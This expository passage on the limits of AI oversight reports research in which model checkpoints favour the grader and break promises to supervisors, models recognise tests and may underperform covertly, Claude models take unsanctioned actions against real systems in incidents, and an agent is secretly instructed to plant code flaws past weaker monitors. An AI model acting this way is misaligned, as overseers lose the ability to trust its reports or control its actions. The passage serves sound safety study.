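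In the methods that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, developers use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. They then train the system to score well on the reward model. Most of the system's queries therefore go to the reward model, which gives a score even for answers unlike any that a person has compared, where an honest overseer might have said "I don't know".

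The theorems also assume that the target stays the same while the learner asks questions. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the worry that a system may learn to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit errors in their judgement. The theorems about wrong answers use an adversary to cover the worst case. Training for high reward can come close to that case, because it steers the system towards inputs where a wrong judgement increases its reward.

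In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Red-teaming and user reports together come closest to an equivalence query, because the developer proposes a whole system and others look for a counterexample. The developer accepts the system when the search stops, even if a counterexample exists. Braverman and colleagues' model of deployment allows for this early acceptance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This is the cycle of proposal and counterexample, except that the counterexamples arrived after people had begun to use the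 model. When a consistent learner changes its rule, the new rule still fits every earlier label. Further training of a language model does not guarantee this, so the developer has to repeat the old tests after each repair.

### Students that do better than their teacher

An overseer may be less capable than the system it supervises. In 2023, Burns and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning a strong model only on the predictions of a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a strong model that reaches 70% with the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues called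 this weak-to-strong generalization.

Theorists have since tried to explain how a student can beat the teacher it was trained to copy. One explanation is that the student can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the true value is 5 for each of three inputs, the teacher's labels are 4, 7 and 7, and the student can only give the same number for every input. The student fits the labels best by answering 6, their average. The teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while the student's is 1. The improvement of 2 equals what theorists call the misfit, the mean squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, (4 + 1 + 1)/3.

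*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of such results:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The student is sure to do better than its teacher if the misfit is larger than the leftover term ε, which is zero in the example. According to the paper, earlier bounds leave ε largely unspecified and often assume that the true rule is in the student's class. Without a limit on ε, a large misfit is little evidence that the student is better, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its teacher a lot.

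The student in the example still answers 6 when the truth is 5, because the teacher's labels are too high on average. If the teacher had labelled every input 6, the student would have copied it perfectly, and both the misfit and the gain would have been zero. The student keeps only the mistakes that are easy for it to copy. An overseer's mistaken belief that 1100 and 1101 are harmless is easy to copy, because the rule "1, 2 and 3" expresses it exactly.

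Many of these explanations give the student an advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes these advantages as greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student with none of these advantages. This student learns through a restricted subspace, which can retain more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse.

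*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that much of the earlier theory doesn't show that practical training methods achieve the improvement. It also cites a proof by Wu and Sahai that, in one simplified setting, the student can shift from generalising well to guessing at random. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore gives an overseer some hope that scattered mistakes won't carry over to the student, but much less hope of this for mistakes that follow a simple pattern, which are probably the ones that similar reviewers would share.

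### Learning what the grader wants

The simplest pattern that covers every mistake the overseer makes is "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the process that scores answers during training. No set of labels can rule out this rule, but a model that follows it should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Comparing the two copies' coding styles shows whether the model follows the grader's supposed preference or the users'.

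Both parts of the documents matter because, when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in earlier trials, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tasks.

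They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

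In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each column, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other for the early checkpoint, and almost 70 times as high for the late checkpoint. An examiner who tested the late checkpoint only under the belief that honesty is rewarded would have seen it keep 91% of its promises and judged it more honest than the early one.

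The checkpoints had no safety training, so the numbers aren't measurements of the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. The effect also varies between models. Training to exploit flaws in the grading raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Even so, the experiment creates a situation in which the intended rule and the grader-following rule give different answers, which more labels could not do.

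### Tests that miss faults

A model that can distinguish tests from real use can pass a test without following the intended rule. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and recognises 90% of tests. Its error rate under test is then 0.1%. Running 299 random cases is normally enough to detect a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. With this model, an overseer who runs them has a 74% chance of seeing no errors, rather than 5%.

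A cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard such results are to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. AISI replayed the scenario for its October 2026 post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

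AISI also found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When asked separately, the model often replied that such an attack would be harmful. So an examiner who relied on its answers about values would have learned little about what it did.

Counting the models that mention a test probably understates how many recognise one. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

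A model can also do worse work than it is capable of, and a test may not reveal this either. An open refusal works like "I don't know" and shows which tasks are affected. If the model holds back without saying so, no single result looks suspicious. Suppose it completes 20% of tasks when it tries, but only 10% on one kind of work where it holds back. An overseer would first have to suspect that kind of work. If the results are independent, they would then need about 200 tasks of that kind and 200 others for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

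Sometimes the fault lies outside the cases that the overseer searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have uncovered it. Anthropic discovered that set later, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

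Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. For hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. This difference fits the theory, since random cases can rule out a common error but not a rare exception. The report also lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

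In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

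### From one objective to a family of requirements

If exact identification is infeasible, an overseer can ask for a weaker guarantee, such as the Aligned-PAC learning that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose in *Alignment via Generalization*. It replaces the single distribution of ordinary PAC learning with a family of requirements. Each requirement has its own distribution of inputs, measure of loss between 0 and 1, and maximum acceptable loss.

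This helps in the earlier case where the rule "1, 2 and 3" meets the PAC standard because 1100 and 1101 are rare. A second requirement can use cases drawn from those two inputs alone, and the rule gets all of them wrong. Better performance on ordinary inputs can't make up for that failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that imitates human drivers very well on wide roads but handles rare hazards badly.

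Their first theorem concerns a finished model. A requirement's score is 0 if the model's loss is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. The developer wants to know how much worse the average score is across the whole family than across the requirements used in training. To estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

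fresh requirements from the family and test each on k = 1/ε examples, with both numbers rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 requirements with 10 examples each. The developer also draws 3,506 times from the training requirements and tests each draw on 10 fresh examples, so the total is 70,120 examples.

An error of 0.1 is large on this scale because, with thresholds near zero, an average score of 0.1 can mean that the model fails completely on one requirement in ten. For ε = 0.01, the estimator needs about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

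Many examples are necessary because testing a requirement on only a few makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose the loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is exactly one half. The true score is 0, but the score measured with k examples is 1/(8k) on average, or 0.0125 for 10 examples. Averaging over more requirements doesn't remove this bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a second estimator, which tests most requirements on very few examples and corrects the bias by using larger samples on a small number of them. The total number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can do better in general. With the constants in their proof, however, it needs about 4 million examples at ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer than the simple estimator only when ε is below roughly 0.0015.

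A pass/fail certificate is much cheaper. The developer accepts the model only if it meets every sampled requirement. Let γ be a margin by which a violation has to exceed the threshold before it counts. Then

2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements with ln 2 / (2γ²) examples each

are enough to ensure that a model with such violations on more than a share ε of requirements passes with probability at most δ. For ε = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples. The cost of this economy is that good models may fail. A model whose loss is exactly at the threshold can miss it through bad luck in the sample, and it has 60 chances to do so.

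Both results apply to a model fixed before the test. If the developer uses the test outcomes to improve the model, the next check generally needs new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must see in training before it tends to satisfy new ones.

They do give a method for satisfying the training requirements themselves. It trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements that earlier models met badly, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. The guarantee assumes that some single model could meet every requirement by some margin and that each round of training works well. With 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem calls for about 24,400 rounds, with one model trained per round. The guarantee also covers only the average over the series, so individual models may violate a requirement.

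The hardest assumption is that the 3,506 requirements are independent draws from a family that represents what the overseer wants. If no requirement in the family concerns 1100 and 1101, the certificate doesn't cover them, however many draws the developer makes. A million near-copies of one requirement don't help either. In effect, the overseer still has to know every kind of danger, even though it no longer has to list every dangerous case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but note that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

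### The cost of conveying many values

How much would an overseer have to communicate to convey everything they want? Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a problem of reaching agreement. Several agents, people or machines, exchange messages until they approximately agree on each of a list of objectives with high probability. For M objectives and N agents, and a tolerance of ε, the worst case requires at least on the order of

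M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

The bound can be manageable even with many objectives. Ignoring constants, it is about 27,000 bits, or a few kilobytes, for a thousand objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 1%. It becomes unmanageable when every situation needs its own objective. With 40 yes/no conditions, M would then be about a trillion, just as an overseer has to label a trillion inputs when the class contains every labelling.

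Nayebi proves higher bounds under further assumptions about how the agents communicate. With D distinguishable states of the world, the communication required rises to the order of M × N² × D bits. It can grow exponentially in D for agents with limited computing power who learn about the world by sampling it and must agree about rare events. Even the 16 inputs of the running example would give a factor of e¹⁶, or about 9 million.

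One objection is that a language model has already absorbed a great deal about human values from its training text, so the overseer only has to indicate which part to use. Nayebi replies that those bits of information still had to be supplied, only earlier. That is true of the total, but bits are far easier to get from existing text than from an overseer's judgement, so the objection has some force in practice. The overseer still doesn't know, though, whether the model has picked the right values out of the text. Nayebi recommends conveying a small set of values for each use and testing the situations where mistakes do the most harm, instead of covering every situation.

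### Limiting how often harm occurs

Another way to avoid this burden is to stop trying to convey the target. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) only limit how often a system causes harm. Their system has a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score each action it proposes.

An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of how far its score lies from the default's score. The system picks the action with the highest value of

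usefulness − λ × penalty.

After each action, the system learns the loss, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, and updates its caution λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the harm rate the developer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α = 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

This simple rule limits the harm rate because λ can't rise for ever. Above some level λ*, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always takes the default and does no harm. The total of (loss − α) over all actions equals the total change in λ divided by η. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over T actions is therefore at most

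α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

With α = 5%, λ* = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the bound is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. It does not assume a concept class, a fixed distribution or favorable situations.

Harm can still be prevented when the overseers' scores contain limited errors. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ and is at most B more useful than the default, a penalty weight of λ = B/κ is enough to prevent harm. Errors that add up to at most E can shrink the penalty by up to 2E, because they can affect both the action's scores and the default's. For B = 1 and κ = 0.5, total errors of 0.2 raise the necessary λ from 2 to 10, which makes the system reject many harmless actions. At E = 0.25, a harmful action may get the same scores as the default, and then no λ, however large, is sure to stop it.

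Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming tasks. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions of increasing thoroughness for each task. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each solution with four random files from the project and then scored it. The default was the least thorough solution.

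| Policy | Solutions with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerated rate of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Tolerated rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerated rate of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed close to its target, but at a tolerated rate of 5%, the system kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points by which the unsupervised agent beat the default. The trade-off between safety and performance was better in a text-based game with ethical dilemmas, where a tolerated rate of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

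In the programming test, the experimenters knew which solutions contained a flaw and reported every harmful choice to the controller. A real overseer may never learn that a choice was harmful. If reviewers notice a random half of the harmful actions, the controller keeps the rate of noticed harmful actions at 5%, but the true rate can settle near 10%. If they notice one in ten, the true rate can reach 50%. Delayed feedback is less of a problem, since a loss that arrives up to D steps late adds at most D/T to the bound.

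Overman and Bayati also warn that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, and if the tolerated rate of harm is 0.1%, a system that destroys a database once in a thousand actions meets that limit.
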